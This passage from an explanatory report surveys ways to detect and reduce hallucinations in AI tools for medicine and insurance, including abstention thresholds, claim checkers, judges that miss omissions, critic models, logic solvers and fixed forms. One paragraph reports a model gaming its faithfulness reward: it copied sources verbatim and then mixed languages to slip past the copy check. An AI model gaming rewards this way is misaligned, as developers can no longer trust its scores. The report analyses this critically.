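- **Finding the right passage.** It had to pick the relevant text from among distracting ones.
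- **Summarising.** It learned to keep to the facts in an article.
- **Checking its own answers.** It practised correcting unsupported statements after writing them.

They then created insurance questions and answers from FAQs and used a language model to check each pair for consistency. Consistent pairs became examples of how to answer, and inconsistent ones became examples of when to refuse.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, on these materials. Its factuality score rose from 74.80 to 81.34 with the four skills alone, 84.99 with the insurance examples alone and 88.42 with both. They report the full gain as 18.21% relative to the starting score, or 13.62 points in absolute terms.

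In the final stage, the model earned rewards for answers that stayed faithful to their source, but it repeatedly found ways to do this without writing better answers. At first it copied the source word for word. When the researchers penalised copying, it mixed Chinese and English, which the check for copied text didn't catch. When they penalised that too, it began to repeat the same sentence patterns, so they added another penalty.

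This training helped reduce the 32-billion-parameter version's hallucination rate on HHEM from 2.8% to 0.6%. But the researchers based part of the reward on HHEM scores, so the model was trained partly to score well on the same detector later used to test it. The 0.6% is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from an independent test would be.

In a blind comparison on real questions from insurance customers, the largest INS-S1 model, after further training for the company's assistant, had a factuality rate of 92.47%, so about 7.5% of its answers failed the factuality check. A general model with similar training had a rate of 89.58%.

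Zhu and colleagues don't report how often INS-S1 refuses, or how many of the refused questions it could have answered correctly. Without those figures, an insurer can't tell how much of the gain in factuality comes from better answers and how much from answering fewer questions.

### The cost of declining

The exam study by Bentegeac and colleagues shows how many right answers a model can withhold when it uses a probability threshold to decide whether to answer. The table gives the results if each model answers only when the probability of the letter it chose is above the best threshold.

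| Model | Accuracy of the answers given | Errors let through | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 96% | 10% | 34% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 82% | 12% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 37% | 34% |

Without a threshold, GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. With one, the model would decline about 28% of the questions, preventing roughly 240 errors but withholding about 470 right answers. If an error loses three points and a right answer earns one, the threshold saves about 720 points and gives up about 470, so it is worthwhile. If an error loses only one point, the threshold lowers the total score.

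These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers appear to have chosen each cut-off using the same questions they tested it on. GPT-4o's cut-off was so close to 100% that an answer with a 99% probability fell below it. As models become more accurate, a larger share of their doubtful answers will be right, so preventing each error may mean losing more right answers. The tradeoff was better in the earlier experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, where declining prevented about two errors for every right answer lost.

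These calculations treat every unanswered question as equally harmless, but some patients can't wait. Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner hits his head at night and asks a chatbot whether he should worry. If the chatbot declines to answer because it is unsure how his medicines interact, he may go to bed with a bleed in his brain. The NOHARM results, described earlier, also show that doing nothing can be dangerous.

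*WHBench* (2026), a test of 22 models on women's health, counts a reply as harmful if it gives unsafe advice or leaves out something needed for safety. The share of harmful replies ranged from 12.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 90.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the models were much better at recognising urgency, with success rates of 88.7% to 100%. A chatbot can therefore be right to tell a patient to get help immediately even when it is uncertain about a diagnosis or a dose. Developers should apply the threshold to the uncertain detail and not to the urgent advice.

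The abstention rule can also take the cost of delay into account. If an error costs c points and declining costs s points, answering is better when:

p > (c − s) / (c + 1)

If a wrong answer loses 3 points (c = 3) and declining loses none (s = 0), the confidence threshold for answering is the usual 75%. If declining loses 1 point, the threshold falls to 50%. A clearly labelled uncertain answer can therefore be better than none, but the lower threshold doesn't justify presenting a 60% guess as fact.

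For example, suppose a customer asks on a Friday evening how long she has to appeal a refused claim, and nobody will be in the office until Monday. The chatbot's sampled answers split between 30 and 60 days. It could tell her that it can't confirm the deadline, advise her to appeal at once and show her where to look for the date in the refusal letter. It shouldn't tell her she has at least 30 days, because the real deadline could be shorter than either answer.

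## Checking each statement against its source

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes every time, but software can catch some of them by comparing each statement in an output with its source. Researchers have tested this mainly on hospital summaries and clinical notes, but an insurer could check a claim summary against the claim file in the same way.

### Splitting, searching and labelling

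Suppose a patient tells her doctor, "I've had this cough for two weeks, and it's worst at night. I'm on amlodipine, five milligrams." The doctor replies, "It could be asthma." An AI scribe then writes a three-sentence note: "Dry cough for two weeks, worse at night. Takes amlodipine 10 mg. Has asthma." A checker processes the note in three steps:

1. **Split.** A language model rewrites the note as short claims, each stating one thing.
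2. **Search.** For each claim, software looks for relevant passages in the source, much as it does in retrieval grounding. A short transcript can go to the checker whole.
3. **Label.** An entailment classifier or a model judge compares the claim with the passages and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed.

| Claim | Passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The cough has lasted two weeks. | "I've had this cough for two weeks" | Supported |
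| The cough is dry. | None | Not addressed |
| The cough is worse at night. | "it's worst at night" | Supported |
| The patient takes amlodipine. | "I'm on amlodipine" | Supported |
| The dose is 10 mg. | "five milligrams" | Contradicted |
| The patient has asthma. | "It could be asthma" | Contradicted |

Three of the six claims fail. A checker that labelled whole sentences would reject all three sentences, and the doctor would have to work out which part of each was wrong.

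The label for asthma depends on the checker's instructions. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) instructs its model judge to treat certainty as part of the claim. A claim that states a diagnosis as fact counts as contradicted if the reference only raises it as a possibility. An insurer could use the same rule to catch a claims tool that turns "claimant reports whiplash" into "claimant has whiplash".

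An entailment classifier is a small model trained on pairs of texts. For the claim about the dose, it might give a probability of 96% to "contradicted", 3% to "not addressed" and 1% to "supported" (the figures are invented). Some checkers compare the claim c with one passage d at a time and keep the highest score:

support(c) = max over d of P(d entails c)

This is fast, but it fails when a later passage overrides an earlier one. In the consultation where the clinician proposed a thumb spica and immediately took it back, the proposal alone could give the false claim a high score. A model judge can read all the passages together and explain its decision, but it needs more computing, and its verdicts depend heavily on how strict its instructions are, as the scribe audit showed.

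Splitting can also introduce errors. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a summary that listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The splitting model produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan can't detect. *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues) reports that models vary widely in how they split clinical notes. Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent facts than Gemini. A hallucination rate per claim therefore depends partly on which model splits the text.

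### VeriFact and hospital summaries

VeriFact, developed at Stanford, checks a summary of a hospital stay against the patient's record. It splits both into statements, retrieves up to 50 facts from the record for each statement in the summary, and gives them to a model, which judges the statement. VeriFact labels a statement "not supported" if the record contradicts it or supports only part of it, and "not addressed" if the record doesn't mention it.

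One AI-written summary stated that a 77-year-old man needed a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. According to the nursing notes, staff had inserted the tube for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the statement "not supported".

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on the records of 100 intensive care patients. Each patient had one summary written by a doctor and another by Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. Three clinicians labelled each of about 13,000 statements, and the researchers took the majority view or settled the label by discussion. On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the final labels for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims.

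The journal version (*NEJM AI*, December 2025) reports 93.2% for the best set-up. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports that this outperformed the clinicians, whose highest rate of agreement with each other was 88.5%.

That comparison favours VeriFact. The researchers compared its labels with a majority view, which removes many individual mistakes, but they compared each clinician with other individual clinicians, who also make mistakes. Suppose each clinician chooses the correct label with probability a, there are only two labels, and mistakes are independent. Two clinicians then agree with probability:

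a² + (1 − a)²

If this equals 88.5%, a is about 94%, so a typical clinician would match the correct labels about as often as VeriFact did. That is still useful, because the clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment.

Agreement was much lower on the statements that matter most, those that at least one clinician marked "not supported". Clinicians agreed with each other on these only 31–34% of the time. For comparison, agreement would be 33% if two of three clinicians always agreed and the third always dissented. The high overall figure therefore comes largely from statements that everyone accepts, and a hospital should ask how well a checker does on the disputed ones.

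VeriFact also did worse on summaries written by doctors. Even with the two negative labels combined, its labels matched the clinicians' on only about 79% of statements. The doctors had drawn on conversations and notes from other wards that were missing from the records VeriFact used. The same problem could arise when a doctor corrects an AI draft, because the checker may flag a true detail she adds if it appears nowhere else in the record.

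### Experts, laypeople and models without a source

A patient often has no document to check a chatbot's answer against. *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues) tested how well people and models detect hallucinations in this situation. GPT-3.5 wrote answers to 2,077 health questions, with deliberate hallucinations in about three-quarters of the answers. One answer listed cold air and dairy products as causes of pneumonia.

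For the MedHaluDetect comparison, the researchers recruited 30 people with degrees in health or medicine and 30 without. Each group judged a sample of 500 answers, and three models also acted as detectors. The researchers scored detection by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for answers with and without hallucinations, so a detector can't do well by giving every answer the same label. The experts scored 0.70, the laypeople 0.57 and GPT-4, the best of the models, 0.56.

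All three models are long out of date, so their scores don't show how well a current model would do. The experts' method is of more lasting interest, because they combined their own knowledge with trusted references they could check against, such as UpToDate and the NHS website. The researchers prompted the models to flag answers that deviated from the correct one, but didn't include the correct answer in the prompt. When the researchers added the experts' reasoning, GPT-4's score rose by 6.3%.

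Even the experts had difficulty with longer questions. They scored 0.79 on short questions based on health articles but 0.57 on questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Those questions averaged 42 words and often included personal circumstances.

### Planted errors and the base-rate problem

CuraView (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026), a checker for discharge summaries, scores highly when a source is available. It converts each patient's record into a graph that links facts such as diagnoses, drugs and test results. The graph helps it connect a drug in one table with a note in another that the patient stopped taking it. CuraView then grades each sentence as clearly supported, indirectly supported, unsupported or contradicted by the record.

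The researchers tested CuraView on 1,103 sentences from the summaries of 50 patients whose records were not used in training. It found 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of the sentences it labelled as contradictions really were. But a language model had planted the errors, for example by changing a dose of aspirin from 81 mg to 325 mg. CuraView had been trained on errors made in the same way, so it may do less well on mistakes that models make spontaneously.

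Errors are also much rarer in ordinary notes than in a test like this. Suppose 15 of 1,000 sentences are false, close to the 1.47% that Asgari and colleagues found. Suppose also that a checker catches 90% of the false sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones.

| | False sentences | True sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 13.5 | 49.3 | 62.8 |
| Not flagged | 1.5 | 935.7 | 937.2 |
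| Total | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |

The checker raises about 63 flags, of which about 14 are right. The other 49 are false alarms, because 5% of a large number of true sentences is more than 90% of a few false ones. In general, if a share π of sentences is false, and the checker flags a share r of the false sentences and a share f of the true ones, the share of flags that are right is:

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

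Here, the share of flags that are correct is 0.0135 / (0.0135 + 0.04925), or about 22%. To raise it to half, the checker would have to wrongly flag only about 1.4% of true sentences, down from 5%, while still catching as many false ones.

By the same calculation, about 7% of CuraView's flags might be right in notes where only 1.5% of sentences are false. This assumes that 40% of the test sentences were contradictions, the share that its error generator rewrites by default. The published figures would then mean that CuraView wrongly flagged about 19% of the other sentences. The real share of correct flags depends on the mix of sentences in the test, but the precision of 76.5% would not carry over to notes with so few errors.

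For a doctor whose notes average 29 sentences, 1,000 sentences is about 35 notes. She would see nearly two flags per note, but only one correct flag in every two or three notes. If each flag took 30 seconds to check, she would spend about 25 minutes on false alarms. Clinicians in the VeriFact study needed 2.4 minutes for each judgment, and at that rate the false alarms would take her two hours. Showing the relevant passage beside each flag should make checking faster.

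If four flags in five are wrong, a busy reader may start dismissing them without looking, and then the checker no longer protects anyone. Reading only the flagged sentences is the opposite mistake. Unflagged sentences are much less likely to be false than the average sentence, but about one in 600 still is, and a reader who skips them will miss those errors.

A tool can reduce the burden by taking importance into account. *CARE* (2026) grades each sentence of a medical summary both for factual support and for whether it is essential, relevant or unnecessary. A tool could interrupt the doctor for an unsupported diagnosis or change of medication and put less important flags in a list. The share of correct flags might not rise, but the doctor would spend her time on the ones that could affect the patient.

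### Why these checkers miss omissions

A checker that splits a note into claims can only check what the note contains. If a scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, the checker has no claim about the allergy to label, and the note can still get a perfect score. Deleting every line that is hard to verify would raise the score.

A model judge that reads the full transcript and the full note could in principle detect the gap. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also carried out the scribe audit, tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They started with notes that they had checked and corrected against the transcripts, then made flawed versions with a single error each. They removed a fact in 293 of these versions and added or altered one in 202.

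The measure was how often a judge scored the flawed version below the original, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Judges from a second model family also did worse on omissions.

Fox and colleagues tried to make the judges more reliable by asking them to look for missing information as well as errors, replacing yes-or-no answers with scores, and combining eight judgments. They also reworded the instructions, both by hand and with software. None of these changes made the judges reliable enough to use. One judge already in commercial use had an instruction not to count omissions as errors. Deleting it reduced the share of omissions the judge detected from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit request to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but the judge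 wrongly flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

Their explanation is that an omission leaves no text to examine. A judge can look up "10 mg" in the transcript, but "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to look for. Reversing the check solves part of this problem. The software lists the facts in the transcript, then looks for each one in the note:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. The average was about 39.
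2. Another model removes duplicates and facts that the transcript doesn't support, and grades the rest by importance.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The last step works better than averaging because a single missing allergy hardly changes an average score. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

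Fox and colleagues also tested using a single prompt to have one model list the facts and check them all, with enough computation to reason through the task. The table compares both methods with ordinary judges.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge giving a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best ordinary judge answering yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
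| Separate steps, one check per fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt that lists and checks | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt found 58.9% of critical omissions, compared with 39.7% for the separate steps, and cost less than five cents per note. But it gives only a score, so the doctor has to reread the whole note to find the problem. The separate steps identify the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, which the doctor can check in seconds.

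The benchmark may favour these methods, because the researchers also built it by listing facts from transcripts. Some evidence suggests that this doesn't explain the whole gain. A simpler fact-listing method with different prompts was about as good at telling flawed notes from complete ones. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the separate steps and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which method had given which verdict, the physician sided with the separate steps every time. However, the physician co-wrote the paper, and the team sells evaluation tools.

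Both methods still miss most notes with omissions. They do especially badly when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere, such as a finding left out of the examination section but mentioned in the diagnosis. The separate steps caught none of these cases, and the single prompt caught 4 of 57.

The settings also didn't transfer to real products. With the single prompt, nearly all complete notes in the benchmark scored 10 out of 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower. The same rule would have flagged 44% of the commercial scribes' notes in which the audit had found no error. A hospital would have to choose a new threshold using its own notes.

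### Errors that the model and the judge share

A model used as a judge can miss an error because it would have made the same one. In VeriFact's original test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the AI summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims. Chung and colleagues gave it different instructions for each task, but these didn't change what it had learned in training.

Suppose a heart patient's chart contains "MS", meaning mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The model misreads the abbreviation and writes "history of multiple sclerosis". If the judge is the same model, it may misread "MS" the same way and label the claim supported. If 5 of the 15 false sentences in the earlier example came from such shared misreadings, and the judge caught 90% of the other 10, it would catch only 9 of the 15. A test with planted errors probably wouldn't reveal this weakness, because those errors don't come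 from the model's own misreadings.

Using a judge from another model family should help, but models with different names can belong to the same family. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), the latest release of the VeriFact data, includes verdicts from Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and two models called DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama. The DeepSeek models are versions of Llama retrained on another model's output, so they may share some of Llama's mistakes.

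Several models can also vote on whether a statement is faithful to its source. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, five models checked facts in summaries of cancer research. Their combined verdicts matched those of human experts best when a fact needed at least four votes to be accepted. Agreement was then 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Using more models also reduced the share of claims that the models accepted but the experts considered hallucinations. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the models make, and both model families that Fox and colleagues tested had trouble with omissions.

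### When the source is wrong

VeriFact treats everything in the patient's record as true, so it would accept the false line about topiramate in the migraine patient's chart. Each later note that copied the line would look like further evidence, although all the copies came from the same mistake.

Old entries cause a similar problem. In the earlier warfarin example, the search might miss the one note that records the change of drug. Even if the search finds it, the judge has to treat that note as overriding the others. Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact did about equally well whether they sorted the retrieved facts by date or by relevance, and concluded that the judge seemed insensitive to order and time, which is a serious weakness when checking a current medication list.

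Clinicians' notes aren't a safe substitute for the transcript. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one important discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Researchers often use such notes as the correct answer when they grade AI scribes, so a scribe can lose points for recording something the clinician left out.

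A better check uses the earliest available source. For a clinical note, that is the recording of the visit, because the transcript may contain errors too. For a claim summary, it is the original medical report rather than the adjuster's description of it.

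## Second models, written rules and fixed formats

The checkers in the previous section label doubtful statements for someone else to deal with. Developers can also build tools that change or block a faulty output before anyone relies on it. They can have a second model criticise a draft and the first model revise it, use a logic program to test an answer against written rules, or replace free text with a form.

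### A critic for underwriting

Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, tested a critic on applications for business insurance. Their system works in four steps:

1. **Draft.** A model reads the application, inspection reports and relevant parts of the insurer's guidelines. It recommends accepting the application, declining it or referring it, and cites a source for each supporting fact.
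2. **Critique.** A second model receives the draft and the reasoning behind it. Its instructions are to check every stated fact against the application, look for unsupported assumptions and test the decision with a hypothetical scenario.
3. **Revise.** The first model revises its draft to address the criticisms. The system allows only one round.
4. **Decide.** A human underwriter accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation.

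In one case, a restaurant's application stated that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed a full bar. The first model missed the contradiction and recommended cover at the standard rate. After the critic pointed it out, the first model made its recommendation depend on clarifying the alcohol sales.

Roy and Singh ran 500 cases with and without the critic:

| | Without critic | With critic |
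|---|---|---|
| Cases with a hallucination | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Decisions that matched the experts' | 92% | 96% |
| Risky applications wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Median processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Model cost per case | $0.29 | $0.55 |

The hallucinations included claims that a property had a monitored alarm when the application didn't mention one. The critic raised accuracy from 85% to 93% in the 150 complex cases and from 98% to 99% in the 100 simple ones.

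### How far to trust the underwriting results

Experts reviewed the outputs and classified the errors, counting any ungrounded claim as a hallucination. Roy and Singh don't report how many experts labelled each output, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which outputs a critic had already checked. Experts who knew might have reviewed those outputs less carefully. The 11.3% figure is also odd, because 11.3% of 500 cases is 56.5.

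The human baseline is 100% because the experts' decisions were the answer key, not because underwriters never make mistakes. Elsewhere the paper gives a human benchmark of 98% for complex cases. It reports no hallucination rate for humans. The study can therefore compare two versions of a tool, but it can't show whether either is more accurate than an underwriter.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, both wrote the recommendations and acted as the critic, so the critic had the same knowledge gaps as the model it checked. In one case, neither detected that a daycare centre on the premises triggered a special rule. But a model can miss something while writing a recommendation and find it when prompted to look for errors. Of 30 cases with planted contradictions, the first model detected the problem in 13 by itself and in 27 with the critic's help.

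Roy and Singh didn't test a critic from another model family, or a second attempt without the instruction to be sceptical. It is therefore unclear from their results how much of the improvement came from the criticism and how much from giving the model another chance.

The critic found 87% of the genuine problems, and revision fixed 91% of those it flagged. At those rates, about 79% of problems should disappear (0.87 × 0.91), but the share of cases with a hallucination fell by only 66%. This may be because a case with two hallucinations still counts if revision removes only one, or because some revisions introduced new hallucinations.

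The critic flagged 45% of cases, and about one flag in eight was a false alarm. An insurer handling mostly simple renewals would probably see a higher share of false alarms. Roy and Singh used curated cases, which are tidier than real applications, and describe their results as an upper limit on what an insurer could expect.

### Self-critique on hospital notes

Liao and colleagues tested a similar method on five small open models, using the 962 questions about discharge summaries on which their Med-HEAL collection is based. Each model answered a question and then looked for the most significant error in its answer. If it found none, it kept the answer. Otherwise, the software gave the model's description of the error back to it, along with a correct answer about a similar patient, and the model tried again. The model then compared its two answers and kept the original if the revision seemed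 worse.

| Model | Right answers before | Right answers after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 85.9% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 92.8% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% | 94.1% | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 98.0% | No |

These figures count correct answers, so they include improvements to incomplete answers as well as hallucinations. A model has to identify its own mistakes, which BioMistral mostly couldn't do. Long discharge summaries took up most of the input it could process at once, and it often wrote unrelated medical facts instead of a critique. Qwen3 had few errors left to correct. Showing the models examples of right and wrong answers without the critique gave little or no benefit.

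GPT-4o judged the answers, and Liao and colleagues adjusted its results for its own mistakes:

p = (p̂ − f) / (t − f)

Here p̂ is the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted, t is the share of right answers it accepts (95.4%) and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts (15.4%). The denominator is 0.80, so the adjustment makes every improvement a quarter larger. DeepSeek's gain was about 7.2 percentage points before the adjustment and 9.0 after it. The estimate of f is uncertain because it comes from only 13 wrong answers, two of which GPT-4o accepted. The table gives the method's best result for each model, which makes the gains of one or two points less convincing.

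### Testing an answer with logic

A solver is a program that works out whether a statement follows from a set of rules. Its verdict depends only on the rules and facts it receives, whereas a critic's can change with its instructions. Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Automated Reasoning checks, a product that uses a solver to test chatbot answers. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works.

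Before any customer asks a question, a language model splits the company's policy into passages and translates each rule into logic. Staff who know the policy can read the rules in structured English, correct them and test them with sample questions. When the chatbot drafts an answer, models translate that into logic too, separating the premises (the facts of the customer's case) from the conclusion. The solver then compares both with the rules.

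Suppose a dental policy covers crowns after 12 months of membership, or immediately for customers who had dental cover before they joined. In logic, the rule is:

covered ⇔ (months ≥ 12 or prior_cover)

The chatbot tells a customer, "You've been a member for 8 months and had no dental cover before that. Your crown is covered." The premises are months = 8 and prior_cover = false, and the conclusion is covered = true. Under the rule, covered is false because 8 is less than 12 and the customer had no prior cover. The solver marks the answer as invalid and identifies the rule it breaks. The tool can then block the answer or request a new draft.

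The solver's three main results are:

| Result | Meaning | Example, if the chatbot promises cover |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion must be true | 14 months of membership |
| Invalid | The conclusion must be false | 8 months, no prior cover |
| Satisfiable | It could be either | 8 months, prior cover not mentioned |

For a satisfiable answer, the solver gives one scenario in which the conclusion is true and one in which it is false. Here the scenarios differ in the customer's prior cover, so the chatbot could ask about that.

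Solvers are particularly useful when several rules interact. An and colleagues give the example of a visitor over 65 who has $35.40 and wants to enter a park in the low season. The chatbot said this wasn't enough, and two Claude models judged that answer valid. The solver found that she could get in for about $35.34 by buying discounted credits, even though using credits reduces her senior discount. The chain of exceptions in the construction policy described earlier poses a similar problem.

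### Errors in translation

Translation is the weak step because a language model still writes the formulas. For the crown rule, it might write only that a customer with 12 months or prior cover is covered. That is true but leaves open whether anyone else is covered, so the solver would find the false promise at 8 months satisfiable instead of invalid. It would be worse to leave out a condition, such as the requirement that prior cover ended less than a month before the customer joined, because the solver would then prove some false answers valid.

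The premises can also be false. If the chatbot falsely states that the customer has been a member for 14 months, the promise of cover still follows logically and passes the test. To catch this, the insurer would have to take the number of months from its membership records.

To reduce translation errors, the AWS product has several models translate each answer and uses the solver to check whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all the translations must agree. This doesn't help if the models all misread the answer in the same way or if the policy's rules are wrong. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

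Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, also treat translation as the fundamental difficulty. Three of the four work at AWS. They trained a small model on translations by a larger one and tested it on general logic problems. Its first attempt was right 44% of the time, compared with 16% without the training, and at least one of ten attempts was right 55% of the time. Larger models may do better, so these figures don't give the product's error rate. But according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), even leading models translate unreliably unless their instructions require a fixed vocabulary and logic that a solver can read.

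### The research behind the 99% figure

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS repeated the 99% figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, which recommends the product to healthcare organisations, among others.

The closest published result is from An and colleagues, who report 99.4% "soundness" on a test called ConditionalQA-logic. Soundness is the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals:

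soundness = 1 − wrongful approvals / all decisions

The product wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, for a score of 99.4% (1 − 10/1,689). But a checker that rejected every answer would score 100% on this measure. The table compares the product with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model judge.

| Checker | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | Soundness |
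|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS product, three translations | 169 (15%) | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| AWS product, one translation | 317 (28%) | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Model judge with extended reasoning | 622 (55%) | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |

The product failed to approve 85% of the valid answers, and 42.4% of all its decisions were right. It made far fewer wrongful approvals than the model judge, mostly because it approved fewer answers of every kind. Of its 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, compared with the 13 expected if its approvals had been wrong as often as the judge's.

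The advertised 99% may come from a different test, because AWS announced the figure three months before Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) released the first version of their paper. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the claim to "unambiguous translations", which could exclude many of the answers the product failed to approve. A hospital or insurer considering the product should ask what share of correct answers it approves under the buyer's policy. A low share is tolerable if the chatbot can use the solver's explanation to write a better answer, but each new attempt takes time.

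### Forms with defined fields

A claims tool that fills in a form can invent less than one that writes a summary. For each field, the software can block every token that would break the format by setting its probability to zero. If the only options for injury severity are "minor", "moderate", "major" and "catastrophic", the model can choose the wrong one, but it can't invent a surgery.

Requiring a page number and a short quotation for each value narrows this further. For example, a tool might give the date of first symptoms as 3 March, citing page 14 and the words "pain began on 3 March". Software can check that those words are on that page, and an adjuster can find them in seconds. This check would usually catch a date with no basis in the file, but it would miss a real quotation used in the wrong field, for example if the tool gave the date of the accident as the date of first symptoms.

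A required field can also create a hallucination. Suppose a form asks whether the claimant had back pain before the accident, and the file doesn't mention it. Left to answer freely, the model might give "not stated" a probability of 95%, "no" 3% and "yes" 2% (the figures are invented). If the form accepts only "yes" or "no", the software removes "not stated" and rescales the others:

P(no) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 60%

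The tool will probably enter "no", and the adjuster will see a definite answer where the model had almost no evidence. Adding "not stated" to the options fixes this problem, provided the insurer doesn't treat blank answers as failures.

### Tests on medical and warranty claims

Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, built a tool that turns medical claim files into 36 fields for actuaries. GPT-4o mini extracts details from each document, then combines them. When documents conflict, the tool gives more weight to a settlement note or a doctor's letter than to an early phone call. It provides a reason, a source document and a confidence score for each value.

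They describe "unknown" as one of the tool's protections against hallucination, but only three of the 36 fields offer it, and none of those three is among the 14 they chose for validation. If a file doesn't explain why a worker fell, the tool still has to choose between equipment failure, an environmental hazard, human error and multiple causes. They also planned to measure success partly by how many fields the tool filled, which rewards guessing.

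Two pharmacists rated the tool's output for 20 synthetic claims on ten qualities, such as accuracy and reasoning, and gave average scores of 4.01 and 4.22 out of 5. A score of 4 doesn't mean that 80% of the fields were right. The pharmacists' agreement was moderate, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 38 of their 200 pairs of scores differed by at least two points. A language model wrote each claim's documents from a single profile of the case to keep the facts consistent. Real files contain more contradictions, abbreviations and scanning errors, so the tool would probably do worse on them.

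An output can follow a fixed format and still be wrong. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on about two million past car warranty claims to write the repair in a fixed format, given the customer's complaint and the cause of the fault. On 200 claims checked by people, every output had the right format, but only 81.5% matched the repair on record closely enough to count as correct. The other 37 were marked wrong or incomplete, in some cases because the records were poor. Accuracy was 92% on the claims with clear records.

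A format check would accept a plausible but wrong entry such as "repaired tyre" for a tyre with a damaged sidewall, because "repaired tyre" is as valid in the format as "replaced tyre". Mechanics generally replace these tyres because a repair is unsafe, and only four of 2,953 such claims recorded a repair. The trained model predicted one repair. Without the training, the same model predicted 262 and another model predicted 65.

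The warranty tool predicts a repair instead of extracting one from the file, but it words its predictions as finished work, for example "Corrective actions included: repaired right front wheel". That sentence would be a hallucination if it entered the claim file before anyone had done the repair.

### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the three methods. The costs come from different tasks and cover different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

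| Method | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic and revision | Unsupported facts, contradictions between documents, overlooked risks | Errors that both models make | An extra $0.26 and 5 minutes per underwriting case |
| Rules and solver | Conclusions that break a written rule, including rules that interact | False premises, mistranslated rules | Staff time to check the rules, several translations per answer, many valid answers not approved |
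| Fixed format | Invented text outside the permitted fields and, with quotations, values with no basis in the file | Wrong values in the right format | $0.50 to $5 and 5 to 10 minutes per medical claim for the whole extraction |

A critic suits work that requires judgment, such as underwriting, where nobody could write all the rules in advance. A solver is better for questions about waiting periods and eligibility, as long as the insurer can accept withholding or rewriting many correct answers. A fixed format is most useful when the output goes to another program or to an actuary who needs the same facts from thousands of files.

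An insurer can also combine these methods. A form could take the crown patient's start date from the membership record, with a reference, and pass the date to the solver as a premise, so the chatbot could not invent it. The critic could then check whether the chatbot's explanation matches the solver's result.

Even this combination can't correct a false source. In the earlier migraine case, the form would cite the right page of the signed note, and the solver would mark the refusal as valid.

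## Human review

The doctor who saw the migraine patient could have corrected the false line about topiramate before signing the note. Hospitals, insurers, their suppliers and some regulators rely on people to catch such errors. In Great Britain, according to Fox and colleagues, a scribe that summarises consultations is not a medical device, provided that a clinician reviews the summaries.

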